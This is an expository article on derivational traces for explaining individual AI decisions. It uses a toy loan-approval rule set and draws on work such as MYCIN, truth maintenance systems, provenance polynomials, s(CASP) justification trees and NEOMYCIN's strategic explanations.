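# Derivational traces as a basis for explaining individual AI decisions

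## Two questions about an AI system: how it works and why it decided this case

A derivational trace is a record of how a computer system reached one decision. It lists the rules or methods the system applied, the values it applied them to, the intermediate conclusions it drew, and the order of the steps. AI researchers have worked with such records since the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s, largely so that users could ask a program why it gave its advice. Agents built on language models now produce similar records. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), for example, starts from logs of an agent's actions, tool calls and intermediate states.

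The argument for keeping a trace is that an explanation read from the record of a decision ought to be closer to what happened than an explanation composed afterwards or a set of scores for how much each input mattered. Whether it is closer depends on what the record contains and on what the person asking wants to know, because "explain this system" can mean asking how the system works or why it produced this output for this input.

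### The general question and the instance question

Someone who asks a bank how its software assesses loan applications is asking a general question, and the answer is the same for everyone until the bank changes the software. A refused applicant usually wants to know why the software refused *them*. This is an instance question, and the answer to it is an instance explanation, which has to mention facts about that applicant and may be false of the next one.

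The machine-learning literature mostly calls these "global" and "local" interpretability. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) illustrated global interpretability with the key features that govern galaxy formation, and local interpretability with the reasons for rejecting a particular loan application. They hypothesized, and left for others to test, that global understanding matters when the goal is science or the detection of bias, and local understanding when somebody needs a justification for a specific decision. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) still sorts methods into global and local, and describes local explanations as the most common kind for deep neural networks.

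The question people ask tends to depend on their role. According to *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability in language processing, customers need local explanations because the decisions affect them directly. Physicians who rely on such systems also need local explanations, while business decision-makers and scientists generally prefer global ones. Developers may want either, depending on whether they are investigating an unusual case or improving a component.

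The survey adds that evidence about individual decisions can build up into a picture of the whole system. A lender with ten thousand traces on file could count which rule accounts for most refusals, which would partly explain how the system works. It is harder to get from a general description to an explanation of one decision. *Rule Generation for Classification* (2021) criticises the assumption that a model is interpretable simply because it has few rules, since this presumes that the same set of rules can explain every decision. Refused loan applicants might expect an explanation specific enough to help them change their status, but an applicant who receives all the rules still has to work out which ones mattered.

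Two systems from the Georgia Institute of Technology illustrate the difference between the two questions. *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model* (Goel, Sikka and colleagues, 2022) reports on five focus groups with fifteen prospective users of Skillsync, which matches companies that need staff training with colleges that can provide it. The groups produced 52 questions. The largest category, with sixteen, concerned the tasks a user could carry out ("How do I add a competency?"). Skillsync's question-answering agent can answer "What is an alignment score?" by fetching a definition from a database, without using any particular training request.

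The second system, SAMI, pairs up online students who share interests. Preston de Miranda and colleagues report in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) that an earlier version could answer "What kind of data does SAMI learn from?" but not "Why was I matched with student x?" They call the first question static and the second episodic, defining "episodic" as "the derivational trace in a given instance of decision making".

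The two questions also differ in when they can be answered. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) distinguishes explanations of "system functionality" from explanations of "specific decisions", using credit scoring as its example. Before any score exists, the provider can describe the types of data it considers, the categories in its decision tree and what lenders will do with the result. It can normally tell a customer which of their data counted, and with what weight, only after the decision. The paper allows for an exception when the model is very simple and the provider has disclosed it fully, since one can then in principle predict the rationale in advance.

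Their article was mainly about law. They argued that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, then about to take effect, obliged companies to explain only functionality. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had turned away a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The court held that such a customer has a right to an explanation of how the decision in their own case was made, and that the explanation must enable them to understand and challenge it. The judgment, as quoted by the data-protection site datenschutz-notizen, refers to "the procedure and principles actually applied". A brochure on how credit scoring works would probably not meet that standard, but a record of the run might if the customer could understand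 it.

### Two hypotheses about systems that explain themselves

In *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents*, Sushri, Dass and colleagues (2024) turned the two questions into two research hypotheses. Their agent is VERA, a learning environment where students build models of ecosystems and simulate them.

In their version, the general question is how an interactive agent may introspect on its design and explain its functioning. They hypothesise that it can do so if its designers represent the design as a TMK model, a structured description of the agent's tasks, methods and knowledge. The instance question is how the agent may explain "its results for a given input instance". They hypothesise that the agent can "construct a derivational knowledge trace for the given instance" by "processing through the TMK model", and then "generate an explanation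 by reflecting on the trace". A description of the design is enough to answer the general question, but the instance question also requires a particular input and a record of what the system did with it.

Several words in these hypotheses have a plain meaning that is easy to lose.

A *rule* pairs a condition with a conclusion. If the condition holds for a case, the system may draw the conclusion, and programmers then say the rule fires. A *method* in a TMK model is larger than a rule. It is a procedure for accomplishing a task, and it often contains smaller tasks.

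An *intermediate state* is something the system derives between the input and the decision. For example, suppose a nurse reads 39.5 degrees on a thermometer and writes "fever" on the chart. "Fever" is an intermediate state because the nurse derived it from the reading and whoever makes the diagnosis will use it.

The *trace* is the record of all this for one input. "Derivational knowledge trace" and "derivational trace" mean the same thing.

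*Reflection* is a second process that takes the trace of an earlier process as input and draws conclusions about that earlier process. A short program that searches a log file for the last rule to fire would qualify, even though the word suggests an inner life. *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also separates reflection from decision making and action, but uses the term more broadly. Its simplest reflective agent contains models of itself and of others, and uses them to explore what-if questions about actions it has generated.

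### Where the word "derivational" comes from

The adjective "derivational" goes back to the computer scientist Jaime Carbonell's work at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, though Sushri and colleagues do not cite him. That work was mainly about solving problems, not explaining the solutions. Carbonell had built a program, ARIES, that tackled a new problem by finding the solution to a similar one and altering it until it fitted. This worked for algebra problems and route planning, but it works badly where similar problems have solutions that look nothing alike. Carbonell (1983) gave an example from programming. A person who has recently written quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, in Pascal can write it in Lisp without much trouble. Yet the two programs may share hardly a line, and translating the Pascal step by step gives poor Lisp. The programmer does better to reuse the series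 of decisions behind the Pascal program, keeping the strategy of dividing the list and sorting the parts but reconsidering the choice between arrays and lists.

He therefore proposed derivational analogy, in which the problem solver stores the derivation along with the solution. For each decision, it records the alternatives it considered and rejected, the reasons for its choice, and links to the later decisions that depend on it. When it faces a similar problem, it goes through the stored derivation one step at a time and keeps each step if the reason for it still holds. Otherwise, it looks for another justification, tries one of the rejected alternatives, or abandons the analogy.

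*Derivational Analogy* (Carbonell, 1985) already used the term "derivational trace" and included a diagram in which earlier steps or outside knowledge justify each step. It also called these traces annotated "audit trails" of the reasoning process. For a failed line of attack, the solver kept only the decision that opened it and the reason it failed, so storage grew with the depth of the search rather than the number of possibilities visited. *Derivational Analogy in Prodigy* (Veloso and Carbonell, 1993) reported results from the first full implementation. Performance improved by a large margin on transport problems with the same structure, and by less on problems that shared only part of it.

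The 1985 report also describes interviews with naval experts, which Carbonell's team conducted while building a prototype system for diagnosing fires on ships and in buildings. The team found the experts "incredibly poor" at stating general rules that accounted for their own behaviour. But when the team showed them video simulations of fires at much reduced speed, the experts gave elaborate accounts of what they would do, with fairly complete justifications for each action. The evidence is anecdotal and comes from one project, but these experts could explain a particular case much better than they could explain how they worked in general. Carbonell concluded that a system might do better to learn from the worked cases than from the rules.

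### A loan decision in five rules

A very small lending program is enough to show what a trace contains. It has five rules:

- **R1.** If monthly debt payments are above 0.4 of monthly income, the applicant has a high burden.
- **R2.** If the applicant has missed two or more payments, the applicant has a poor history.
- **R3.** If the burden is high, refuse.
- **R4.** If the history is poor, refuse.
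- **R5.** If neither refusal rule has fired, approve.

The program tries R1 and R3 first, then R2 and R4, and R5 last. A refusal stops the run.

An applicant earns 3,000 a month, pays 1,500 a month on existing debts and has missed three payments. The program divides 1,500 by 3,000 and gets 0.5, which is above 0.4, and so the run produces this trace:

| Step | Rule | What the program read | Result |
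|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | income 3,000; debt payments 1,500 | high burden |
| 2 | R3 | high burden | refuse; run stops |

"High burden" is the only intermediate state. The program never tries R2, R4 or R5, and it never reads the number of missed payments, although the application included it.

Suppose the bank answers the general question instead, and tells the applicant that it refuses people who have a high debt burden or a poor payment history. This is correct, and an applicant who compares it with their own file will conclude that they failed on both counts. In a sense they did, because three missed payments would have been enough for R4, but the missed payments played no part in this refusal. If the programmer had put R2 and R4 first, the same applicant would have been refused because of the missed payments, and the debts would have played no part. The two versions of the program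 give every possible applicant the same answer. They differ only in their traces, and therefore in the correct explanation of this applicant's refusal.

The program also falls under the exception that Wachter and colleagues allow, because anyone who has the five rules and their order can work out the trace by hand before the bank runs the program. Few real lending systems are this transparent, but a toy example lets us check any proposed explanation of the refusal against the entire mechanism.

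Even here, the two-line trace fully records what happened but leaves an applicant, or a bank officer reviewing the file, with other questions. It shows that the program looked at the burden before the payment history, but not why. Carbonell would have had the solver store a reason with each choice. R1 uses 0.4 rather than 0.35 or 0.5, and nothing in the program records where that number came from. The trace also doesn't show what would have changed the result. It cannot confirm that paying off some of the debt would have been enough, because with a lower burden the program would have gone on to R2 and read the missed payments.

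## What a derivational trace contains and how questions are answered from it

The two-row trace of the loan refusal lists the rules, their input values and their results. With hardly any extra computation or storage, a program can also record the facts available before each step and the goal it was working on. A second, fairly simple program can then use the expanded trace to answer questions about the run.

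### A formal definition

If the state of a system is the set of facts it holds at one moment, then a trace of *n* steps is a sequence

*T* = ⟨*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ⟩, with *e*ᵢ = (*s*ᵢ₋₁, *m*ᵢ, *θ*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ).

Here *s*ᵢ₋₁ is the state before the step, *m*ᵢ is the rule or method applied, *θ*ᵢ lists the values substituted for the rule's variables, *g*ᵢ is the goal that the step served, and *s*ᵢ is the state afterwards. The first state, *s*₀, is the input, and the last one contains the decision. In every step, applying *m*ᵢ to *s*ᵢ₋₁ with the values *θ*ᵢ must give *s*ᵢ.

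For the refused applicant, the trace now looks like this:

| Step | State before | Rule | Values bound | Goal | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | income 3,000; debt payments 1,500; missed payments 3 | R1 | income = 3,000; payments = 1,500 | find out whether the burden is high | adds "high burden" |
| 2 | the same, with "high burden" | R3 | burden = high | decide the application | adds "refuse" |

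Because each step has to be correct, an auditor who has the five rules can check the trace by redoing it. But this check can't show that the program took those steps. A different record could apply R2 to the three missed payments to get "poor history", and then apply R4 to refuse. Every step would be correct for this applicant, and the record would end in the right decision, but the program never ran those rules. Any sequence of correct steps from the input to the decision is a *derivation* of the decision. The trace is the derivation that the program actually went through, and the only way to know which one that was is to record the run or repeat it exactly.

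A program does not need to copy the whole state at every step, since it can rebuild the state from the input and the additions. Some interpreters keep part of the history anyway because they need it to run. *An Approach to the Abstract Interpretation of Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2026) describes one whose state consists of the current constraints on the variables and the sequence of all calls so far. The interpreter checks that sequence before it evaluates anything new, to avoid contradictions and infinite loops.

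### List, tree or graph

The simplest way to store a trace is as a chronological list, with the program appending a line whenever it does something. Most logs of language-model agents have this form. A list preserves the order of events, but to find out what a conclusion was based on, someone has to search back through steps that may be irrelevant.

A goal tree arranges the same steps by purpose. Its top node is the overall goal, and below each goal stand the rules the program tried in order to reach it and the smaller goals that those rules raised. If the lending program worked from the goal downwards, its tree for the refused applicant would be:

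```
decide the application
    R3 (succeeded)
        find out whether the burden is high
            R1 (succeeded)
                income: 3,000, from the application
                debt payments: 1,500, from the application
```

R3 now appears above R1 because the program tries R3 first but cannot apply it until it has determined the burden. R1 is still the first rule to fire.

The third form is a dependency graph, in which arrows lead from every conclusion back to the facts and rules that produced it. It leaves out the goals and usually the order, but it is the best of the three for separating what a decision depended on from everything else the program did.

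### HOW and WHY in MYCIN

The goal tree became the standard basis for explanation through MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. According to Southwick's review of the field, *Explaining reasoning* (1991), MYCIN's explanation facility grew out of a debugging aid. The original program had a command that printed an English translation of the rule it was considering, but this was not enough. Randall Davis then replaced that command with one called WHY and added the history tree, a record of the whole consultation.

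MYCIN reasons by backward chaining. It starts with a goal, such as identifying an organism from a blood culture, and looks up the rules that could achieve it. If MYCIN has not yet determined whether a rule's condition is true, doing so becomes a subgoal, which it pursues by trying further rules or prompting the doctor for the answer.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues (a 1977 paper, revised for Bruce Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 volume on MYCIN), describes the resulting history tree. Each node records a goal and how the program tried to reach it. The tree also records whether each rule succeeded and, if it failed, why. In the paper's example, the top goal is the identity of ORGANISM-1. Rule 003 bears on the identity but mentions the organism's category, so the category becomes a goal. Rule 037 bears on the category and has a condition about where the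 patient caught the infection, so the program asks whether it was acquired in hospital (question 15).

Instead of answering, the doctor can type WHY. The program then moves one level up the tree and prints a message that the information will help determine the category of the organism, followed by Rule 037 in two parts. The first part lists the conditions already established, which are the organism's gram stain, shape and need for oxygen. The second gives the open condition and what would follow from it: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up another level, to Rule 003 and the identity of the organism.

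To answer a HOW question, MYCIN moves down the trace instead of up. It numbers the conditions it prints, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how it established the oxygen requirement. MYCIN then finds the node for that goal and names Rule 027, which gave one value a certainty of 0.8 and another 0.2. If the doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

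MYCIN's command names can mislead. WHY means "why are you asking me this?", so it makes sense only during a consultation. An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" is asking a HOW question in MYCIN's terms.

Both commands work on the loan example. The answer to HOW for "refuse" is R3, because the burden is high. For "high burden" it is R1, because 1,500 divided by 3,000 is 0.5, which is above the limit of 0.4. For the income, the answer is that the applicant stated it on the form. If the program collects its data through an interview and has just asked for the monthly debt payments, the answer to WHY is that R1 uses them to determine whether the burden is high. A second WHY gives R3, which would refuse the application if the burden is high, and a third reaches the top of the tree. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* teaches the same two commands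 in its section *Knowledge-Level Explanation*, and its demonstration program prints "Because that is what you asked me!" at that point. Neither command can produce a reason for the figure 0.4, a gap that critics of rule traces soon noticed.

After a consultation, doctors could also ask MYCIN questions in ordinary English. The program matched each question against about fifty patterns to identify its type, then passed it to a small routine for that type, called a "specialist". The specialist searched the history tree, picked a sentence template and filled in the blanks. When asked how MYCIN knew that ORGANISM-1 was *E. coli*, the specialist listed three rules, which had raised the running certainty to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74. It added that the doctor had also suggested *E. coli*, with certainty 0.3, in reply to question 9. Unlike the loan refusal, which has a single chain of support, a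 MYCIN conclusion can rest on several rules, and a HOW answer has to name them all.

The specialists also needed information about how the rule interpreter worked, such as what makes it skip a rule. MYCIN had no readable description of its own interpreter, so the programmers wrote this information into the specialists by hand. If somebody had changed the interpreter without updating the specialists, some explanations would have been wrong even though the history tree was still correct.

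### What a belief rests on

Suppose the bank's programmer rearranges the lending program to draw all its intermediate conclusions before applying any refusal rule. For the same applicant, the chronological list now has three entries: R1 gives "high burden", R2 gives "poor history", and R3 gives the refusal. An explanation based on the whole list would include the missed payments, even though the refusal did not depend on them.

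Truth maintenance systems store the information needed to leave such steps out. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces the name to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which described an independent module that maintains the beliefs of a problem-solving program. Whenever the program draws a conclusion, it gives the module the conclusion and its justification, meaning the beliefs it used directly. Following the justifications backwards leads to the inputs on which the conclusion depends. In the rearranged lending program, "refuse" leads back to "high burden" through R3, and "high burden" leads back to the income and the debt payments through R1. Neither justification includes "poor history", so the explanation omits R2 even though it ran.

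These records had uses besides explanation. In 1977 Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman had already used dependencies to decide which assumption to give up when a program ran into a contradiction, so that it did not have to undo its most recent choices one by one. The records also let a system revise its beliefs. If the bank discovers that the 1,500 was a typing error for 900, the module withdraws the figure and everything that depended on it, including "high burden" and "refuse". "Poor history" remains, R4 applies, and the program refuses again, but with a different explanation.

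Doyle's justifications can list beliefs that the system must *not* hold as well as beliefs that it must hold. The loan example needs this because R5 approves an applicant if neither refusal rule has fired, so the justification for "approve" depends on the absence of "high burden" and "poor history". If the system later comes to hold either belief, the approval loses its support.

### All the derivations at once

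Database researchers have studied a similar problem. Someone who gets a surprising answer from a query wants to know which table rows it came from, and the record of those rows is called the answer's provenance. The simplest kind is the set of all rows that contributed. For the refusal, that set would contain the debt ratio and the missed payments, but it would not show whether the bank needed both to refuse or whether either would have been enough.

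*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) replaced the set with a polynomial. Every input row gets a tag, such as *p* or *r*. When a query combines rows to produce a result, it multiplies their tags, and if the same result can be produced in several ways, it adds the products. In Datalog, a rule language for databases, each derivation tree for an answer therefore contributes the product of the tags on its leaves, and the answer's tag is the sum of these products.

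To write the polynomial for the loan, let *a* be the tag of the applicant's debt ratio and *b* the tag of the missed payments. The method tags data, not rules, so we give each rule an extra fact ("R1 is in force") with its own tag, *r*₁ to *r*₄, so that the rules appear in the polynomial.

1. R1 combines its own tag with the debt ratio, so "high burden" has the tag *r*₁·*a*. (The test against 0.4 succeeds and contributes a factor of 1.)
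2. R3 combines its tag with "high burden", which gives *r*₁·*r*₃·*a*.
3. In the same way R2 gives "poor history" the tag *r*₂·*b*, and R4 turns this into *r*₂·*r*₄·*b*.
4. These are two alternative routes to the same result, so they add:

refuse = *r*₁·*r*₃·*a* + *r*₂·*r*₄·*b*

Substituting different numbers for the tags answers different questions. With 1 for every tag, the polynomial equals 2, the number of derivations. Changing *a* to 0 represents an applicant whose debt ratio no longer counts against them. The result is 1, so the bank would still refuse. Paying off some of the debt would therefore not have been enough, which could not be determined from the two-row trace. Running the program again with a lower debt would give the same answer.

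Green and colleagues give an example of why a bare set of rows is not enough. Two answers to a query both depend on rows *r* and *s*, but their polynomials are 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. If *s* is unreliable, the first answer is still supported by *r* alone, but the second has no support left.

But the polynomial does not show which derivation ran. Putting R2 and R4 first would change the trace but not the polynomial. It also omits the order of rules within a term, because *r*₁·*r*₃ equals *r*₃·*r*₁. The polynomial explains why the rules and the data support the refusal, but the bank needs the trace to explain how this particular refusal was reached. Here the trace matches the first term.

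Listing every derivation can also be impractical because the number of derivations can grow exponentially. Cabalar and Muñiz (2023), in *Model Explanation via Support Graphs*, illustrate this with a chain of firing squads on *n* hills. On each hill a captain signals, two riflemen fire, and the captain on the next hill signals on hearing a shot. Either rifleman's shot is enough, so each signal after the first has two possible explanations, as does the prisoner's death at the end. There are therefore 2ⁿ explanations of what happened, so ten hills, with 31 facts in total, have 1,024 explanations. With recursive rules, a fact may have infinitely many derivation trees.

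Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026), in *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, doubt that people have much use for many explanations that differ only marginally, and propose showing a few that differ as much as possible. Each explanation is a set of input facts sufficient for the result, and the distance between two explanations is the number of facts that appear in only one of them. The task is to choose *k* explanations with the largest total distance. They proved that this is NP-hard even for a fixed query with a single rule, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their exact method was practical only for up to three explanations. An approximate method, which guarantees at least half of the best possible total, finished most runs in well under a second and usually came much closer to the best total than guaranteed.

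### When the reason is that no rule fired

Refusals are the easy case, because a rule fires and the explanation can point to it. Suppose another applicant also earns 3,000 a month but pays only 900 on debts and has missed one payment. The program approves the loan. A trace that records only the rules that fired has one line, R5, which gives the applicant no information about their own finances. R5 fired because R3 and R4 did not, and the reasons for *that* lie in attempts that failed. The program has to log those too:

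| Attempt | Rule | What the program read | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | income 3,000; debt payments 900 | failed: 0.3 is not above 0.4 |
| 2 | R3 | no "high burden" | failed |
| 3 | R2 | one missed payment | failed: fewer than two |
| 4 | R4 | no "poor history" | failed |
| 5 | R5 | neither R3 nor R4 fired | approve |

In the formal definition, a failed attempt is a step that leaves the state unchanged and records the condition that failed. The bank can now tell the applicant that it approved the loan because debts take 30 per cent of their income, below the limit of 40 per cent, and because they missed only one payment.

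MYCIN's history tree already contained such notes, and its specialists used them to answer negative questions. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program searched its rule base for rules that could have concluded streptococcus and found one, Rule 033. It then checked the record of the consultation for what had happened to that rule. The rule required a spherical organism, and MYCIN had never tried it because the organism was already recorded as rod-shaped. The answer requires both the rule base and the record, since a rule that the program never tried leaves nothing in the log.

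Scott and colleagues therefore distinguish between rules that succeeded, rules that failed, and rules that the program never tried in a given case. The difference between the last two matters for the first loan applicant. The program never tried R2 for that person, but the rule would have succeeded if tried. An explanation that did not separate "failed" from "not tried" could leave the applicant believing that their payment history was in order.

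Other kinds of record have the same difficulty. The polynomials of Green and colleagues cover only rules with positive conditions, so they do not cover R5. *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (2008) notes that its explanation graphs can explain why something is false, unlike the support graphs then used in program analysis. The system in *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (Zhao, Subotić and Scholz, 2019) attaches a short note to every fact it derives, from which it can later rebuild a proof. A missing fact has no such note, so when a fact the user expected does not appear, the user guides the system's search through the rules that might have produced it.

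The reasoning system s(CASP) can also explain an absence without logging failures, by turning it into something the program can prove. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system's compiler writes a second set of rules, the dual rules, that state when each conclusion does *not* hold. The loan program has only two grounds for refusal, so an applicant is refused if and only if the burden is high or the history is poor. Negating both sides turns "or" into "and", so an applicant is not refused if and only if the burden is not high and the history is not poor. The burden is not high if the ratio is 0.4 or less, and the history is not poor if the applicant has missed fewer than two payments. "Not refused" now has its own rules, so the approval has an ordinary proof that ends in the applicant's figures.

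### Justification trees in current logic programming

s(CASP) belongs to answer set programming, a branch of logic programming in which the programmer writes rules and constraints and a solver looks for sets of facts, called answer sets, that satisfy them. One program can have many answer sets or none. Most solvers first replace every variable with every possible value and then search the result with methods borrowed from satisfiability solving. Arias and colleagues remark that this does not match how people perceive reasoning. s(CASP) starts from a question and works backwards, much as MYCIN did. According to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), it returns only the part of an answer set that is necessary to support the query.

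The justification tree comes from the successful proof, and s(CASP) can print it in English. It prints "because" where a rule connects a conclusion to its conditions and "there is no evidence that" before a negated condition, and programmers can supply better wording for each predicate. Arias and colleagues tried this on an advisory program for chronic heart failure that encodes about 80 pages of medical guidelines. The tree for a recommendation of ACE inhibitors includes the stage of the disease and a measurement of 0.35 for the heart's pumping capacity. It also shows that there is no evidence of danger in taking the drug, because there is no evidence that the patient has a history of angioedema (a dangerous swelling) or is pregnant. A doctor may well want to check those two points, but the justification that another tool, xclingo, produced for the same recommendation left them out because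 xclingo explains only what is true.

xclingo works on the output of a conventional solver. Cabalar and Muñiz define the graphs on which it now relies. Every true fact in an answer set gets the label of one rule that could have produced it, no label appears twice, and arrows run to each fact from the facts that its rule required. If the graph has no cycles, it counts as an explanation. *Comparing Non-minimal Semantics for Disjunction in Answer Set Programming* (2025) still uses this definition. With R1 to R4 written as plain rules without any order, our first applicant's "refuse" could carry the label R3 or the label R4, so there are two explanations, just as the polynomial has two terms.

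*An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) surveys fifteen methods of this kind and runs several tools on the same small program about a 25-year-old donkey. Under the program's rules, a donkey over ten is old, the manager sells old donkeys that are not musicians, and every unsold donkey is a musician. The program has two answer sets, one where the donkey is sold and one where it is a musician, and the rules don't favour either.

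When a user asks why the donkey is sold, xclingo's answer is that it is a donkey and old. A second tool, xASP2, adds a node for "not a musician" and marks it as an assumption. s(CASP) gives the fullest answer, adding that there is no evidence that the donkey is a musician, because "it is assumed" that it is sold. This explanation is circular because the program is circular. A reader couldn't tell from xclingo's answer that the sale depended on an arbitrary choice.

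Eiter and colleagues also observe that most of the methods explain an outcome after the fact, by reconstructing the reasoning behind it. In the terms used above, such tools produce a correct derivation, but not necessarily the one the solver followed. This may be what the user wants, since a faithful log of a modern solver would consist largely of guesses and dead ends. But for an auditor who needs to know what the program did, the derivation is only a substitute for that log. s(CASP) comes closer because its tree is a by-product of the search, but the tree omits the attempts that the system abandoned.

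In *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues (2026) used s(CASP) to control a simulated drone that inspected objects, looked for debris and trespassing vehicles, sprayed garden beds and delivered packages. In each cycle the program queries s(CASP) for an action, and s(CASP) returns the possible actions, each with its proof tree. The drone carried out all five tasks in the scenarios they tested, and in one scenario it correctly skipped a garden bed blocked by rubble.

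Kimbrell and colleagues call the decisions "guaranteed to be correct and explainable". This guarantee assumes that the facts the reasoner receives are true. In the object-inspection task, those facts came straight from the simulator, but in a real drone an image model would supply them. If the camera missed someone, a proof that starts from "nobody is near the garden bed" would rest on a false premise. The program also has a fallback rule that accepts any legal action when it finds no better one. When the program uses that rule, the tree shows only that the action was legal.

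### What recording costs

Recording a justification adds little to s(CASP)'s running time. Arias and colleagues measured the heart-failure query at 340 milliseconds without a justification, and the longest version of the tree added at most 15 per cent. xclingo needed one minute and 53 seconds for the same query. The program had 1,024 answer sets because treatments unrelated to the question could be either chosen or not, and xclingo worked through all of them. s(CASP)'s own developers ran this comparison in 2020, on a single query that suits s(CASP) particularly well. The drone took about a second for each reasoning cycle, and could usually run the cycle while still completing its previous movement.

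The figures from Zhao and colleagues come from much larger runs. They built their method into Soufflé, a Datalog engine for analysing programs, and tested it on Java code where the analysis derives tens of millions of facts. With each fact they store only the rule that produced it and the height of its shortest proof, because storing complete proofs would repeat the same sub-proofs many times. When somebody asks about a fact, the system uses these two values to find the facts one level below, and it can repeat this until it reaches the input. Storing the values made the analysis take 1.27 times as long and use 1.45 times as much memory on average. The user sees the shortest proof, however the engine first derived the fact.

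The alternative is to record nothing and rerun the analysis when a question comes up. This is reasonable for a loan decision, but a precise analysis of a larger Java program can take days. The proofs are also hard to read. Even the shortest ones in these analyses can be more than 200 levels tall, so Zhao and colleagues let the user open a proof a few levels at a time and follow only the branch that looks wrong.

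## What a rule trace leaves out

A proof contains only rules, values and results, however far a user expands it. William Clancey discovered the limits of this while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. GUIDON could not explain to students why a rule was correct or why MYCIN's questions came in a particular order. The job had looked straightforward because experts had supplied the rules and MYCIN could already explain how it used them.

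In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey traced both failures to knowledge that the rule writers used but never wrote down. Other researchers then found ways to record some of it, which made the complete explanation even longer, so they also had to decide how much to give the user.

### Why the questions come in this order

Under MYCIN's Rule 535, if the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17 and the patient is an alcoholic, then there is some evidence for two kinds of bacteria. The order of the conditions makes no logical difference, but it controls the consultation because MYCIN pursues them as subgoals from first to last. The program establishes meningitis before considering whether it is bacterial, and settles that before considering particular bacteria.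 The rule's writers assumed that children are not alcoholics, so they included the age condition to stop the program from asking about a child's drinking.

Of the rule's five conditions, only the alcoholism is evidence about which bacteria are present, but a doctor who types WHY sees all five in the same form. MYCIN also cannot explain that it is working from general diseases to specific ones, because that plan exists only in how the rule's authors arranged the conditions.

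MYCIN tried some rules in an arbitrary order. When several rules could achieve the same goal, it tried them by number, and the numbers reflected only when each rule was entered. For example, it considered alcoholism before steroids because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543.

The loan program has the same gap, because it doesn't record why it tests the debts first. The programmer may have chosen that order because the debts are already on the application form, while the bank has to pay a credit agency for the payment history, or may just have happened to type the debt rules first. The trace would be the same either way.

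Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* described a rebuilt version of MYCIN that separated the diagnostic strategy from the medical knowledge. The strategy consists of tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and metarules, which determine how to carry out a task. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) counted 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which mentions medicine. One metarule has the program ask about anything that further characterises the finding it is considering. The medical knowledge includes the fact that severity characterises a headache. Together, they make the program ask how severe a patient's headache is.

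When the user asks why the headache's severity matters, NEOMYCIN responds that its current task is to characterise the data it has just obtained, and that severity is a characterising feature of headache. The user can also request an abstract version, which gives the general principle without mentioning headache. Typing WHY again moves up to the task that called the current one, much as MYCIN moved up its goal tree.

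These answers need a record of the run as well as the metarules. NEOMYCIN keeps an "audit trail" of each task it calls and each metarule that succeeds, along with the hypothesis or finding involved. This is a derivational trace of the strategy, and it lets the program give different reasons for similar questions. For example, NEOMYCIN asks about fever and about a history of granulomas (small areas of inflammation) as part of the same task, testing a hypothesis. But it asks about fever because fever is strongly associated with infection, and about granulomas because they would make tuberculosis more likely.

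A lending program built this way might have a metarule to test conditions that need no further data before those that do. Its explanation could then include that it tested the debts first because their amount was already on the form. If the order was arbitrary, the programmer would have no metarule to write, and it would be useful for the bank to know that too.

Making strategy explicit took a lot of work. Clancey reports many hours of consultation with the original authors to work out the purposes of MYCIN's rules and conditions. Hasling and colleagues found that the tasks and metarules had to contain all of the control, because the program could not properly explain any step that was still determined by an ordinary function or a hidden chain of medical rules. They eventually had to rewrite MYCIN's functions for obtaining data and applying rules as tasks and metarules too.

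Even then, NEOMYCIN could not explain why its metarules came in a particular order or what justified them. In his retrospective *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey pointed out a further drawback of spelling out such reasons. NEOMYCIN had a metarule for asking a general question before a specific one. If its designers replaced this metarule with the conditions under which it makes sense, such as being in a hurry and looking for a rare finding, the program would need information on how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. It might also fail to ask a general question in a situation they had not foreseen.

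Researchers at Ohio State University tried to avoid writing a new strategy for every system. In *Explaining control strategies in problem solving*, Chandrasekaran, Tanner and Josephson (1989) set aside presentation and dialogue to concentrate on a system's knowledge of its own methods, which they regarded as the source of an explanation's content. The project's final report, *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving* (Chandrasekaran, 1990), describes how the group built systems from "generic tasks" such as classification and routine design. Each generic task has a typical strategy, so a system built from such tasks already contains a description of their strategies that its explanations can use.

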